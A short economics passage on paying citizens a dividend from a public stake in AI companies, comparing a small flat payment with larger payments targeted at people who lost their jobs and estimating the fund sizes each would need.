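With a 5 percent stake, a payment of $1,000 would require the companies to be worth more than the whole world produces in a year. The payment would also grow over time, but slowly. If the shares returned 10 percent a year and the fund paid out 4 percent, its value would grow by 6 percent a year. At that rate, the payment would take about 60 years to reach $1,000, even ignoring inflation.

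The payment could matter much sooner if fewer people received it. The same $10 billion, divided among one million people who had lost their jobs, would give each $10,000 a year. If 17 million people, a twentieth of the population, each needed $30,000 a year, the annual cost would rise to $510 billion. At a 4 percent payout, that would require a fund of almost $13 trillion.

Targeting the money would mean deciding who qualified, and it is hard to prove that someone lost a job because of AI rather than a recession or bad management. The government could avoid this by paying anyone who lost a job for any reason, as unemployment insurance does. But a young programmer who had never been hired would still get nothing, whereas a flat dividend would pay them the same $29 as everyone else.
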